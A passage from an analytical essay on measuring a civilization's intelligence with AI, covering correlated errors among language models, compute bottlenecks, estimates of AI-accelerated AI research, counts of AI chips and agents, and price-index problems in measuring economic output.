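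Steiner's rules describe what a group could achieve, and real groups often fall short because they coordinate badly. On disjunctive tasks, the group also has to recognize which member is right. That is easy when a computer can check a proof, and hard when doctors disagree about a diagnosis. *The Task Space*, an article about research on teams, finds no single answer to when groups outperform people working independently, but it names the task as a key factor. (Experiments on teams come up again in a later section.)

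### Comparing lists of abilities

Since no single rule fits every task, we could list each civilization's abilities separately and compare the lists. One civilization *dominates* another if it is at least as good on every item and better on at least one. As with Crane's philosopher and bacterium, no sensible way of weighting the abilities can then reverse the order.

Dominance becomes rarer as the list grows. If two civilizations were evenly matched and their abilities were unrelated, one would dominate the other on a ten-item list only once in 512 comparisons. Real abilities tend to go together, which makes dominance more common, but a civilization can lose its dominance by losing a single skill.

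A civilization with AI seems to dominate the same civilization without it as long as people keep their old skills and nobody uses AI against anyone else, since people could leave the AI unused wherever it didn't help. But people may forget how to do what machines do for them, and criminals can use the same models as the police. So we would need evidence that the civilization had not become worse at anything on the list.

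When each civilization scores higher than the other on some ability, their ranking depends on how the abilities are weighted. Suppose one scores 8 for science and 3 for settling disputes, while another scores 5 for both. The first ranks higher if science gets more than 40 percent of the weight. Publishing that threshold is more useful than publishing a winner, because readers can compare it with the weight they would give science.

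However, if each ability has a ratio scale and the weights stay fixed, the weighted total always grows by a factor between the smallest and largest growth factors on the list. Depending on the weights, the research group in the last section that calculated 1,000 times as fast and interviewed twice as fast could come out anywhere from 2 to 1,000 times as capable. Anyone who predicts a civilization "a thousand times smarter" on such a list must therefore believe that at least one ability on it will improve at least a thousandfold, and should be able to name it.

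### Averaging judgments that share errors

Some questions can't be divided into parts, and nobody can check their answers in time. A group can answer questions like whether a war will break out this year, or whether a new drug is worth its side effects, only by averaging its members' opinions or by voting.

The Marquis de Condorcet gave the classic argument for large groups in 1785. Suppose voters choose between two answers, each voter is right 60 percent of the time, and their errors are independent. The majority in a group of 11 will be right about 75 percent of the time, and in a group of 101 about 98 percent. As the group grows, the majority's accuracy approaches 100 percent. But if each voter is right only 40 percent of the time, the majority in a group of 101 will be right only about 2 percent of the time.

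Critics of the theorem have mostly attacked its assumption that voters judge independently, since people read the same newspapers and learn from the same teachers. Suppose we change the example so that on half of all questions, every voter repeats the same source, which is right 60 percent of the time, and on the other half they judge independently as before. Even an enormous group would be right on only about 80 percent of questions, because on the first half its members effectively count as one voter.

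For averages, we can calculate the cost of shared errors exactly. Suppose *n* judges estimate some quantity, each judge's error has an average of zero and a variance of *s*², and the errors of any two judges have a correlation of *r*. When we add up the errors, the variance of the total contains *n* terms of *s*² and *n*(*n* − 1) terms of *rs*², one for each ordered pair of judges. The average is the total divided by *n*, so we divide the variance by *n*²:

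$$\text{variance of the average} = \frac{s^2}{n}\,\bigl[1+(n-1)r\bigr]$$

The average of *m* fully independent judges would have a variance of *s*²/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the *effective number of independent minds*:

$$m = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}$$

With a correlation of 0.3, ten judges count as 2.7 independent ones, and a hundred or a million count as about 3.3. However many judges we add, the effective number can't exceed 1/*r*, where *r* is the correlation. Reducing the correlation from 0.3 to 0.1 would triple that limit, so after the first few dozen judges, finding less correlated ones helps much more than adding similar ones.

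The formula applies to averaging judgments, not to dividing up work. If a million copies of an AI model each translate a different book, they produce a million translated books, however correlated their errors are. With shared errors, the same mistranslation would appear in many of the books. Amodei's country of 50 million geniuses could therefore do an enormous amount of work, but at an error correlation of 0.3, averaging their judgments would be only about as accurate as averaging those of three or four independent advisers.

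### How alike language models' mistakes are

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the mistakes of more than 350 models. On one public leaderboard, 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average. If they had picked among the three wrong options at random, they would have agreed a third of the time. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, agreement was 42 percent, compared with 13 percent by chance.

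Comparing the models with random guessing makes their errors look more alike than they are, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, and people would often choose the same ones. This less easily explains why some pairs of models agreed more than others. Models from the same company, or with the same underlying design, agreed more often in their errors. So did more accurate models, even after Kim and colleagues allowed for company, design and size where they had the data. So as models improve, they may make fewer mistakes but share more of those that remain.

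Forecasting errors show a similar pattern. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares the predictions of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and reports an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. By the formula above, the three models count as 1.2 independent forecasters, and adding more models with equally correlated errors would never raise the count above 1.3. The paper cites typical correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, which would put the limit for a human crowd between about 3 and 10.

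This comparison probably exaggerates the difference between models and people. When an unlikely event happens, everyone who called it unlikely is wrong in the same direction, so some correlation is unavoidable. The human range comes from earlier research, and a fair test would give models and people the same questions. Even if the true figure for models were 0.44, nine of them would count as only two. A paper cited in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) has the same figures in its title, *Nine judges, two effective votes*.

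Voting helps less when the voters make the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested models on legal knowledge and found that those that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4 percent. If people could have recognized the right answer when they saw it, this would have been a disjunctive task, in which one correct member is enough, and the group would have scored 98.4 percent. Shared errors may not explain the whole shortfall, because weak members can also drag down a vote. But if 15 models made independent errors and each was right only 70 percent of the time, their majority vote would be right about 95 percent of the time.

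Similar judgments can also matter when nobody takes a vote. Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which each firm interviews the quarter of applicants that its AI model ranks highest. If 20 firms chose at random, 0.3 percent of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20 percent got none. Between five and six firms choosing at random would leave out the same share, so by this measure the 20 firms gave applicants fewer than six independent chances. The models may have agreed partly because a few applicants were unsuitable for the job.

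These studies compare different models, whereas forecasts such as Amodei's involve millions of copies of one model, which are likely to be more alike. Even two closely related versions of Meta's Llama model gave the same wrong answer 97 percent of the time when both were wrong. Running a model several times can average out its random errors, but not the mistakes it makes every time.

### Whether diversity beats ability

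If extra copies add so little, weaker but different minds might add more. Lu Hong and Scott Page made a well-known case for this in *Groups of Diverse Problem Solvers Can Outperform Groups of High-Ability Problem Solvers* (2004). In their simulation, agents search for the highest number on a large ring of numbers. Each agent can jump ahead by any of three fixed distances and stops when no jump leads to a higher number. In a team, another agent then continues from that point. Randomly picked teams did better on average than teams of the best individual searchers, because the best searchers used similar jumps and got stuck in the same places.

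In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), the mathematician Abigail Thompson criticized the theorem that accompanies this simulation as trivial. The theorem assumes that some agent in the population can improve on any solution that isn't the best. In effect, it then compares a team that includes all of these agents with a team of copies of one agent that sometimes gets stuck. In *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities* (2019), Patrick Grim and colleagues changed the simulation so that skill at one problem carried over to similar problems, and found that teams of the best individuals could then come out ahead.

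These criticisms weaken the case for choosing a human committee at random, since no real group of experts consists of identical people. But a data center that runs one model does contain identical copies, so Thompson's objection is weaker there. Developers can give the copies different instructions, though this may not make them different enough. Kim and colleagues cite a study of AI-written code in which one model's answers stayed similar despite changes to the instructions and the amount of randomness.

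A civilization that replaced many human judgments with those of one excellent model could therefore improve its average judgment and still become worse at noticing its mistakes. The section on oversight covers how far this also affects the use of AI to supervise AI.

### When thinking is not the bottleneck

So far, the only input has been minds, but most research also needs experiments, equipment and time. Economists describe such combinations with a *constant-elasticity* formula. With equal weights, it is

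$$Y = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\,T^{\rho} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,K^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}, \qquad \rho = \frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}$$

Here *Y* is output, *T* is the amount of thinking, and *K* is the amount of everything else. All three start at 1. The *elasticity of substitution*, σ, measures how easily more of one input makes up for a shortage of the other.

Suppose thinking grows tenfold and nothing else changes. If the inputs are perfect substitutes (ρ = 1), output is the average of 10 and 1, which is 5.5. At an elasticity of 1, the formula becomes the square root of *TK*, so output is about 3.2. At an elasticity of 0.5 (ρ = −1), output is 1/(0.05 + 0.5), or about 1.8.

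| Elasticity | Output with 10 times the thinking | Output with 1,000 times the thinking | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect substitutes | 5.5 | 500.5 | None |
| 1 | 3.2 | 31.6 | None |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The top row is an additive task, and the bottom row is a conjunctive one, in which the scarcer input limits the output. In the third row, output can never more than double, however much a civilization multiplies its thinking. If its thinking grew 1,000-fold, measures of its intelligence based on thinking and on results would differ by a factor of 500.

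The ceiling equals 2 raised to the power σ/(1 − σ), where σ is the elasticity, so it rises from 2 at an elasticity of 0.5 to 16 at 0.8 and 512 at 0.9. Two forecasters who differ slightly on how well thinking can replace experiments may therefore disagree widely about what a thousandfold increase in thinking would achieve. The elasticity probably also differs between fields such as mathematics and drug development.

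### Faster staff and faster research

AI companies provide a practical test, because their staff report how much AI speeds up their work and outsiders can measure how fast the models improve. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a March 2026 poll of 130 research employees. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview, the company's newest model at the time, as they would have without AI. In the second quarter, Anthropic's engineers wrote eight times as many lines of code per day as in earlier years, which the company calls "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain.

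Kwa (2026), a researcher at the AI evaluation group METR, used the constant-elasticity formula to estimate how much more productive researchers are when they write eight times as much code. The inputs are coding and everything else a researcher does, with half the time going to each before AI. At an elasticity of 1, eight times as much code and no change in other work make a researcher √8, or about 2.8, times as productive. Other elasticities give nearly the same result, because researchers would also have moved time towards or away from coding. The eightfold increase rules out a strict bottleneck, under which researchers would have written at most twice as much code. Even at an elasticity of 0.5, AI would need to have made coding 23 times as fast to produce that increase.

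But longer code isn't always better. AI may use more lines to do the same job, and people use it to write programs they would never have bothered to write by hand. Kwa's example is a tool for drawing diagrams of a project's tasks. After allowing for such problems, he estimates that AI speeds up researchers by a factor of about 2.5.

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* takes the next two steps. In its model, the speed of software research equals the speed-up of staff to the power 0.55, multiplied by the growth in computing power for experiments to the power 0.45. Better software accounts for about two thirds of AI progress, and larger training runs account for the rest. Applying this model to several estimates, with computing power for experiments held fixed and training runs growing at their usual pace, gives the following speed-ups:

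| Estimate of staff speed-up | Staff | Software research | AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redwood Research's own guess, spring 2026 | 1.55 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| Kwa's figure for eight times the code | 2.8 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| Median in Anthropic's poll | 4 | 2.1 | 1.8 |
| Informal staff reports, autumn 2026 | 12 | 3.9 | 2.9 |

The last row starts from a figure in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). The exponents are guesses, and Redwood Research also considers 0.3 and 0.7 plausible for staff. With those values, a fourfold speed-up would make progress between 1.3 and 2.1 times as fast as before.

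What staff mean by "four times" also matters. Redwood Research distinguishes a company whose employees all work four times as fast from one that has four times as many employees, which is worth much less. A third meaning is that this week's work would have taken four times as long without AI. That can be true even if the company gains much less, since this week's work includes many things that people do only because AI has made them easy. The choice of work to compare changes the multiple, as the mix of tasks did in the last section.

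People also misjudge their own speed. In an earlier METR experiment that Kwa describes, software developers believed that AI had made them about 20 percent faster when it had made them about 20 percent slower. They had less experience with AI than Anthropic's staff and used much weaker models, so the result doesn't apply directly to that staff. But in METR's later survey of technical workers (2026), its own staff reported smaller gains from AI than any other subgroup. METR suggests that its staff had such findings in mind.

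In November 2026, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which estimated how much faster Anthropic's models were improving. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), progress on well-defined tasks had roughly doubled in pace, and METR tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI assistance. The estimated speedup ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks were analyzed, and including other companies' models reduced it to 1.4. Outsiders can't fully check the result because Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence.

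A doubling is well below the twelvefold speed-up that staff informally report, but the two figures may be compatible. Cotra calculates that if only software research became faster, it would have to run perhaps two to three times as fast to produce the doubling. If staff and experiments matter equally, staff would then have to work four to nine times as fast, which is the square of that speed-up. She raises this to about ten because good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. The doubling is also consistent with staff overestimating their gains, as the developers in METR's experiment did.

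The doubling is some evidence against the strictest bottlenecks. At an elasticity of 0.5 with equal weights, even infinitely fast staff could only double the speed of software research, which would make AI progress about 1.7 times as fast. If AI assistance caused 80 percent of a doubling, it alone made progress 1.8 times as fast, which is above that limit. But the difference is small compared with METR's range, and the calculation assumes that Anthropic had no more computing power for experiments than before.

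Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes that assumption. When AI makes researchers faster, their company has good reason to buy more computing power to test their additional ideas. Tadepalli estimates that counting this growth separately reduces AI's share of the acceleration to less than half. METR had ruled out faster growth in computing power for training as the explanation, but that doesn't cover computing power for experiments. If Anthropic bought the extra capacity only because AI had made its researchers faster, we could still call the whole acceleration an effect of AI. For a regulator, the cause of the purchase matters less than whether progress depends on it. If it does, limiting the computing power available for experiments would slow progress even if staff kept reporting larger speed-ups.

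## Measuring by computing capacity

Unlike intelligence scores, computing capacity has a true zero, which is the capacity of a world without computers, and it can be added. Two identical chips can perform twice as many operations a second as one, and national totals add up to a world total. "Ten times the computing capacity" therefore has an exact meaning, and analysts can estimate capacity from sales records without testing anyone. Converting operations into intelligence is difficult, however, because a chip can perform as many operations a second while generating spam as while searching for a proof.

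### The world's computers from 1986 to 2007

*The World's Technological Capacity to Store, Communicate, and Compute Information* (Hilbert and López, 2011) is the best-known historical count. *How to Measure the World's Technological Capacity*, also by Hilbert and López, describes the inventory, which covers 60 categories of technology and measures storage and communication in bits and computing in millions of instructions per second. The basic method is to multiply the number of devices by the capacity of each. Hilbert and López counted all information as if it were optimally compressed, so that storing the same song in a more efficient format wouldn't look like a drop in the amount of information.

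By 2007, according to the Kurzweil Library's 2011 summary, people could store 2.9 × 10²⁰ bytes and carry out 6.4 × 10¹⁸ instructions a second on general-purpose computers. The capacities grew at very different rates, and over 21 years the differences compound:

| Capacity | Growth per year | Multiple from 1986 to 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose computing | 58 percent | About 15,000 |
| Two-way telecommunication | 28 percent | About 180 |
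| Stored information | 23 percent | About 77 |
| Broadcasting | 6 percent | About 3.4 |

All four measures are sound ratio scales, and a forecaster could have used any of them to describe the progress of civilization. But hardly anyone would say that people in 2007 were 15,000 times as good at solving problems as people in 1986. Many of the added computers sat idle for most of the day, and much of their remaining capacity went to tasks such as drawing windows on a screen.

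### The stock of AI chips

The most detailed public estimates of today's AI hardware come from Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute. Its *AI Chip Sales* database measures every chip in H100-equivalents, a unit named after the Nvidia chip most widely used in AI in 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI divides each chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's. Google's TPUv7 has a peak about 2.3 times the H100's, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The H100's peak is about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, but software rarely gets close to it, so 10¹⁵ is a convenient round figure for its speed in practice.

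These are estimates, since most chip companies don't publish exact sales. Epoch AI gives most of its figures a 90 percent range of about 1.5-fold in either direction. It covers only the five largest chip designers, counts all delivered chips, including some that aren't running yet, and doesn't subtract retired ones.

In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's stock of AI chips at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. Cuofano's *The State of AI Compute* (2026) gives 21.3 million for the end of 2025, up from 2.5 million in early 2024. Cuofano is a business commentator, not a chip specialist, but his figure fits other evidence. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) counts 3.4 million of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips at the end of 2025 and estimates that they made up roughly 40 percent of capacity. Each is worth about 2.5 H100s, so the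 whole stock comes to about 21 million H100-equivalents.

Two published growth rates are easy to confuse. *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* (Emberson) describes the total stock, which had grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (You) describes the capacity of the chips sold each quarter, which has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. A stock that starts small can grow at a faster rate than the additions to it for a while. If the total stock tripled in 2025, as Epoch AI estimates, it began that year at about 7 million and gained 14 million. Additions 2.5 times as large would bring in another 35 million in 2026, for a year-end total of about 57 million. Epoch AI's *AI chips* page separately lists a finding that capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, which implies about 55 million. At that rate, the stock now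 also doubles about every nine months.

This is much slower than the tenfold growth every nine months that Musk assumed in 2024. Between the two dates in his forecast, a doubling every nine months would multiply the hardware about 22 times instead of 28,000 times.

About 6,400 H100s would nominally match all the general-purpose computers in Hilbert and López's count for 2007. At the end of 2025, OpenAI alone used about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, by the median estimate in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). The comparison is loose because an instruction on an ordinary computer often handles much longer numbers than the 8-bit ones in AI chips.

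### Converting chips into brains

To convert the stock of chips into an equivalent number of people, a forecaster multiplies the number of H100-equivalents by 10¹⁵ operations a second and divides by the number of operations a second that would match one human brain. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith thoroughly estimated this last number in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a 2020 report for the funder Open Philanthropy.

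His main method is to count the signals that pass between neurons. The brain has roughly 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the junctions these signals cross, and an average neuron fires between once every ten seconds and once a second, so there are 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals a second. If a computer needs between 1 and 100 operations to reproduce what each signal does, matching the brain would take 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations a second. Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ operations a second, the middle of this range on a logarithmic scale, would be enough to do what the brain does, given the right software.

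He considered three other methods. One starts from a part of the brain whose job engineers can already imitate, such as the early processing of images in the retina, and scales up to the whole brain. Another uses the minimum energy that physics requires to erase a bit of information. The brain runs on about 20 watts, enough to erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second, which also limits the number of operations if each one erases at least one bit. The last uses the amount of information that moves around inside the brain, but Carlsmith did not get a firm number from it.

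Ten million H100-equivalents would therefore equal ten million brains at the center of the main range, and from 100,000 to a billion across the whole range. The table shows the same calculation for the current stock of about 55 million. The last column assumes the stock keeps growing 2.5-fold a year.

| Operations a second per brain | Ten million H100-equivalents | Current stock | AI chips match eight billion brains |
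|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 1 billion brains | 5.5 billion brains | 2027 |
| 10¹⁵ | 10 million brains | 55 million brains | 2032 |
| 10¹⁷ | 100,000 brains | 550,000 brains | 2037 |

The brain estimate is far more uncertain than the chip estimate. With rapid growth, a 10,000-fold disagreement changes the forecast date by only ten years, which may be why such forecasts look more precise than they are. The 2037 date also requires the stock to grow more than 14,000-fold, which seems doubtful given the electricity and factories needed.

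Altman's forecast that more of the world's intellectual capacity could be inside data centers than outside them by the end of 2028 can be checked in the same way. The stock would then be about 340 million H100-equivalents. That would exceed the capacity of eight billion brains only if each brain were equivalent to less than about 4 × 10¹³ operations a second. Carlsmith's range includes such values, but only near the bottom. Altman may have had another measure of intellectual capacity in mind.

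A brain equivalent also measures only hardware. Carlsmith stressed that creating the right software is a separate and substantial problem, which the conversion assumes has been solved. Because it leaves out software, the measure also works badly on the past. The brains of 1637 presumably performed about as many operations a second as ours do, and there were roughly half a billion of them. By this measure, humanity is now about 15 times as capable as it was then, entirely because there are more people, since the measure doesn't count the effects of schools, printing and four centuries of mathematics.

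### Converting chips into running copies

Another method estimates how many copies of an existing AI model the chips could run at once, without comparing the chips to brains. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, start from the fast memory that AI chips need, because its supply limits how many chips manufacturers can make. They use projected shipments between 2025 and 2027 to calculate how many Nvidia GB300s, a type of Blackwell chip, could be made, then multiply that by the number of agents each can run. An agent here means one continuously running session of a model. It can work all 168 hours of the week, as many hours as 4.2 people with 40-hour jobs.

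Li and Bye find that this hardware could supply the working hours of 140 to 700 million full-time employees if it ran the most capable models. If it ran DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper model, it could support about 1.9 billion agents, which would match the hours of 8 billion employees. For comparison, the United States has about 100 million knowledge workers. Li and Bye count only hours, and they note that agents can work much faster than people and that the quality of the work varies.

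We can also estimate the number of chips behind these totals. Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* reports a benchmark in which one GB300 ran 57.5 agents on DeepSeek V4 Pro. If Li and Bye used a similar figure, their totals imply about 33 million chips, each of which would run only one to five agents with the most capable models. Those chips would be equivalent to about 80 million H100s, or 80 million brains by Carlsmith's central estimate. That happens to fall within the range of about 33 to 170 million agents for the most capable models, but it is less than a twentieth of the figure for the cheaper model on the same hardware.

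Counting words instead of hours makes the gap wider. *Is a compute crunch coming?* estimates that the world's Blackwell chips could have produced between 500 million and 20 billion tokens a second at the end of 2025 with Kimi K2.6, an open Chinese model. Epoch AI calculated how long a chip needs to do the arithmetic and move the data for each stage of the work, then adjusted the results to match 111 real test runs. A token is the unit language models read and write, about three quarters of a word. Someone who speaks 150 words a minute produces about 3.3 tokens a second, so the chips could have generated as many words as 150 million to 6 billion people talking without a pause. By the other conversion, the same chips equaled fewer than 9 million brains.

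Much of this disagreement comes from what each method counts. In Epoch AI's model, reading a document of 8,000 tokens and writing a reply of 1,000 tokens takes about 10¹⁵ operations. By Carlsmith's central estimate, a brain does that many in one second, in which a person could say two or three words. But the brain also handles vision, balance and face recognition in that second, and a machine must match the computation for all of it to count as one brain. Word counts leave out everything a person thinks without saying it. They also count the long private notes that many models write before answering the same as the rest of their text.

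The speed of a chip's memory often limits it more than its arithmetic does. To write each token, the chip has to fetch the model's weights, the stored values it computes with, from memory. If it fetches them once and uses them for hundreds of users at the same time, it does far less fetching per user. In the Wccftech figures, the older Nvidia H200 runs 1.4 agents and the GB300 runs 57.5, a 41-fold difference, though the two chips differ only about 2.5-fold in 8-bit operations. Counting in H100-equivalents leaves out most of that improvement. Li finds in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity for running agents grew nearly twice as much as its 8-bit computing capacity.

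The number of tokens a second also depends on how much text the model has to read, even with the same chips and model. The bottom of the range for Kimi K2.6, 500 million tokens a second, applies when the model reads 128,000 tokens for every 1,000 it writes, as an agent might when working on a large program. The top applies to requests with 8,000 tokens to read.

Running copies seem the better unit for forecasts of the next few years, because they count work that existing models can do. However, a developer can multiply the "population" by switching to a smaller and less capable model. Brain equivalents don't have that problem, but they depend on software that may not exist.

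### Adjusting for better software

Hardware counts also miss improvements in the methods for training and running models. Analysts try to include these with *effective compute*, which is the amount of computing that the methods of a reference year would need to reach the same performance. If a developer uses ten times as much hardware as before, and new methods need only a third as much computing for the same result, effective compute has grown 30-fold.

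The adjustment for falling costs can be larger than the growth in computing. Epoch AI estimates that the computing used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90 percent range of four to six. It also found that the cost of running a model at a fixed level of performance has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level and the test. The Forethought paper's 25-fold yearly growth in AI research effort comes partly from a tenfold fall in cost. Replacing that tenfold fall with Epoch AI's lowest figure would make the growth about 22-fold a year, while the highest would make it 2,250-fold. Over three years, research effort would grow about 11,000-fold in the first case and 11 billion-fold in the second.

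Multiplying growth in hardware by the whole fall in the price of running a model may count better chips twice. The price can fall because the model's methods improved, because chips improved, or because the seller accepted a smaller profit. Only better methods are progress in software, and the growth in hardware already includes better chips.

Effective compute is a kind of equivalent number, so the multiple depends on the test. The 9-fold and 900-fold figures are both correct for the milestones used to calculate them, but neither is the true rate of progress. For the newest achievements, there may be no multiple. Researchers can only extrapolate, because nobody can afford to run an old method on a million times as many chips to check.

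### Altman's logarithm

If Altman's logarithmic rule is right, even a perfect count of resources would not be a count of intelligence. In *Three Observations* (February 2025), he based the rule on scaling laws, which are regular relationships between a model's resources, mainly computing and data, and its measured performance. The usual example of a performance measure is pretraining loss, discussed under single scores for AI models.

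Ten times the computing would then add one step of intelligence, not multiply intelligence by ten. A thousand times today's stock of chips would add three steps. At fivefold growth a year, training compute takes about 17 months to grow tenfold, so models would gain one step every 17 months. Intelligence would rise linearly while spending rose exponentially.

Altman's third observation was that the economic and social value of steadily increasing intelligence grows faster than exponentially. If so, three steps in intelligence could change the world more than the word "logarithm" suggests. For example, one step might separate a model that nearly finds a proof from one that finds it. The rule therefore supports neither "a thousand times smarter" nor "only slightly smarter".

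Altman's rule also applies to a single model, whereas the world's chips can be used in two ways. A company with ten times as many chips could train a better model, which by Altman's rule would be one step more intelligent. Or it could run ten times as many copies of its current model, which would get ten times as much work done if the work divides easily. The world's total computing capacity is the same in both cases, so it doesn't show whether the chips are used for better minds or for more of them.

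### The ceiling and how much of it people use

Computing capacity is most informative as an upper limit, because the world can't run more copies of a model than its chips allow. Running Kimi K2.6, the Blackwell chips of late 2025 could not have produced much more than 20 billion tokens a second. Epoch AI expects this kind of capacity to grow about 3.4-fold a year, which would raise the limit to 68 billion by the end of 2026. If all eight billion people read constantly at 250 words a minute, they could read about 44 billion tokens a second. Actual output is below the limit, but people can't rely on reading everything that AI could write. The limit applies only to a particular model, and better software can raise it without new chips.

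Knowing the hardware also helps to show how fast a machine can think. NVIDIA explains that the agents in the benchmark Wccftech reports have to produce at least 20 or 60 tokens a second, depending on the test. That is about 6 to 18 times the speed of speech, which overlaps the low end of the range of 10 to 100 times human speed in Amodei's definition. But a country of geniuses can't have its maximum population and its maximum speed at the same time, because both depend on the same chips. Serving more users at once lets a chip produce more text in total until its arithmetic units are fully busy, though each user gets an answer more slowly.

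The total does not show how much of the capacity is used to solve problems. At the end of 2025, the five leading developers that Epoch AI tracks used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents, less than a third of the world's stock. OpenAI used about half of its computing capacity that year for research and training, and the other half to run models for users.

A supply of chips also doesn't guarantee that there is work for them. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that demand for tokens was growing about tenfold a year and might soon exceed supply. By October, Li and Bye were asking whether there might instead be too many agents. If developers sold only a fifth of the projected capacity at current prices, their revenue would be $2.6 to $5.3 trillion a year, but at their recent growth rate it would reach only about $1 trillion by the end of 2027. The two estimates use different assumptions about prices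 and models, and both are very uncertain. In a glut, many chips would do nothing useful, but the count of H100-equivalents would stay the same.

A count of chips also leaves out coordination. Naam (2026), in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, is skeptical that running many agents in parallel will dramatically increase capability. Whether it does probably depends on the task and on how much the copies' errors overlap, and a chip count measures neither. A million agents that all try the same failed approach use as much hardware as a million that divide the problem well.

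## Measuring by economic output

The main attraction of measuring a civilization by its economic output is that this mostly leaves out failed work. A failed approach uses as much hardware as a successful one, but customers rarely pay for it. Output also depends on how well people, machines and institutions work together, and economists can measure it without testing anyone.

Output also comes with weights, because many products of mental capabilities have prices even though the capabilities themselves don't. If a haircut costs $30 and a contract costs $600, economists count the contract as twenty haircuts, so they can add up the work of barbers, lawyers and chip designers. The weights reflect what millions of buyers give up to get these things, rather than the judgment of whoever builds the index. The total has a natural zero, and many countries have decades of records.

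However, prices reflect what buyers can afford, so a cure for a disease that mainly affects poor people may count for less than a new perfume. Output can also rise because life has become worse, as when burglars become more skilled and households buy more alarms.

### Three growth rates from one set of figures

*Real output* is the quantity of goods and services produced, after economists remove changes in prices. To remove them, economists have to choose which year's prices to use. Suppose a civilization produces only food and thinking:

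| | Year one | Year two |
|---|---|---|
| Food | 10 units at $1 | 10 units at $1 |
| Thinking | 1 unit at $10 | 1,000 units at $0.01 |
| Total spending | $20 | $20 |

Total spending is the same in both years, so spending alone shows no growth. At year-one prices, the goods of year two are worth $10,010, so output has grown about 500 times. At year-two prices, the goods of year one are worth $10.01, so output has only about doubled. The *Fisher index*, which American statisticians use for GDP, is the geometric mean of these two growth factors. Here it is the square root of 500.5 × 1.998, or about 32.

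All three calculations are correct. The 500-fold figure comes from valuing the thousandth unit of thinking at $10, although people bought that much only because the price had fallen to a cent. The twofold figure uses the later price of a cent for the first unit, although somebody once paid $10 for it. Two forecasters may therefore agree completely about what people will make, even if one says that civilization will produce "500 times as much" and the other says "twice as much."

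The compromise of 32 depends on how much people spend on thinking. If one good becomes *N* times as plentiful, takes a constant share *s* of spending, and nothing else changes, real output grows by a factor of about *N* to the power *s*. For a thousandfold increase in thinking, this gives:

| Share of spending on thinking | Growth in real output |
|---|---|
| 50 percent | 32 times |
| 10 percent | 2 times |
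| 1 percent | 1.07 times |

If people find few new uses for thinking as it gets cheaper, they will spend a smaller share of their income on it, and most of the additional thinking will hardly affect output. GDP could therefore rise only slightly even if the amount of thinking rose enormously.

### The price of light

These calculations assume that a unit of thinking is the same in both years. Real products change, and economists who miss the change can misjudge a product's growth by a factor of a thousand. Nordhaus (1996), in *Do Real-Output and Real-Wage Measures Capture Reality?*, demonstrated this with lighting. He chose lighting because people have always wanted the same thing from a lamp, illumination, which physicists can measure in lumens.

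Nordhaus traced the price of light back to Babylon. In an interview with the radio station WFDD, he described lighting a primitive oil lamp in his dining room and measuring it with a light meter. He concluded that a Babylonian's daily wage bought about ten minutes of light. Using his figures, the website HumanProgress reports that a sesame-oil lamp produced about 0.06 lumens per watt, the electric bulb of 1883 produced 2.6, and a compact fluorescent bulb of 1992 produced 68. In 1800, people had to work about five hours to buy 1,000 lumen-hours of light, roughly what an ordinary 60-watt bulb gives in 70 minutes, but by 1992 they had to work less than half a second.

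Nordhaus found that traditional price indexes had overstated the growth in the price of light since the beginning of the nineteenth century by a factor of between 900 and 1,600, and so had understated the growth in its output by the same factor.

Suppose a $1 candle gives 100 units of light, and then a $2 bulb arrives that gives 2,000. The price of light has fallen tenfold, from 1 cent a unit to a tenth of a cent. But a statistician who compares candles with last year's candles, and later bulbs with last year's bulbs, never records the fall, because it happened when people switched from candles to bulbs.

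Correcting the thousandfold error for light would have only a small effect on GDP as a whole. If lighting had taken 1 percent of spending throughout, the correction would add about 7 percent to two centuries of growth. The effect on total output would be large only if statisticians had made similar errors for many other products, which Nordhaus considered possible.

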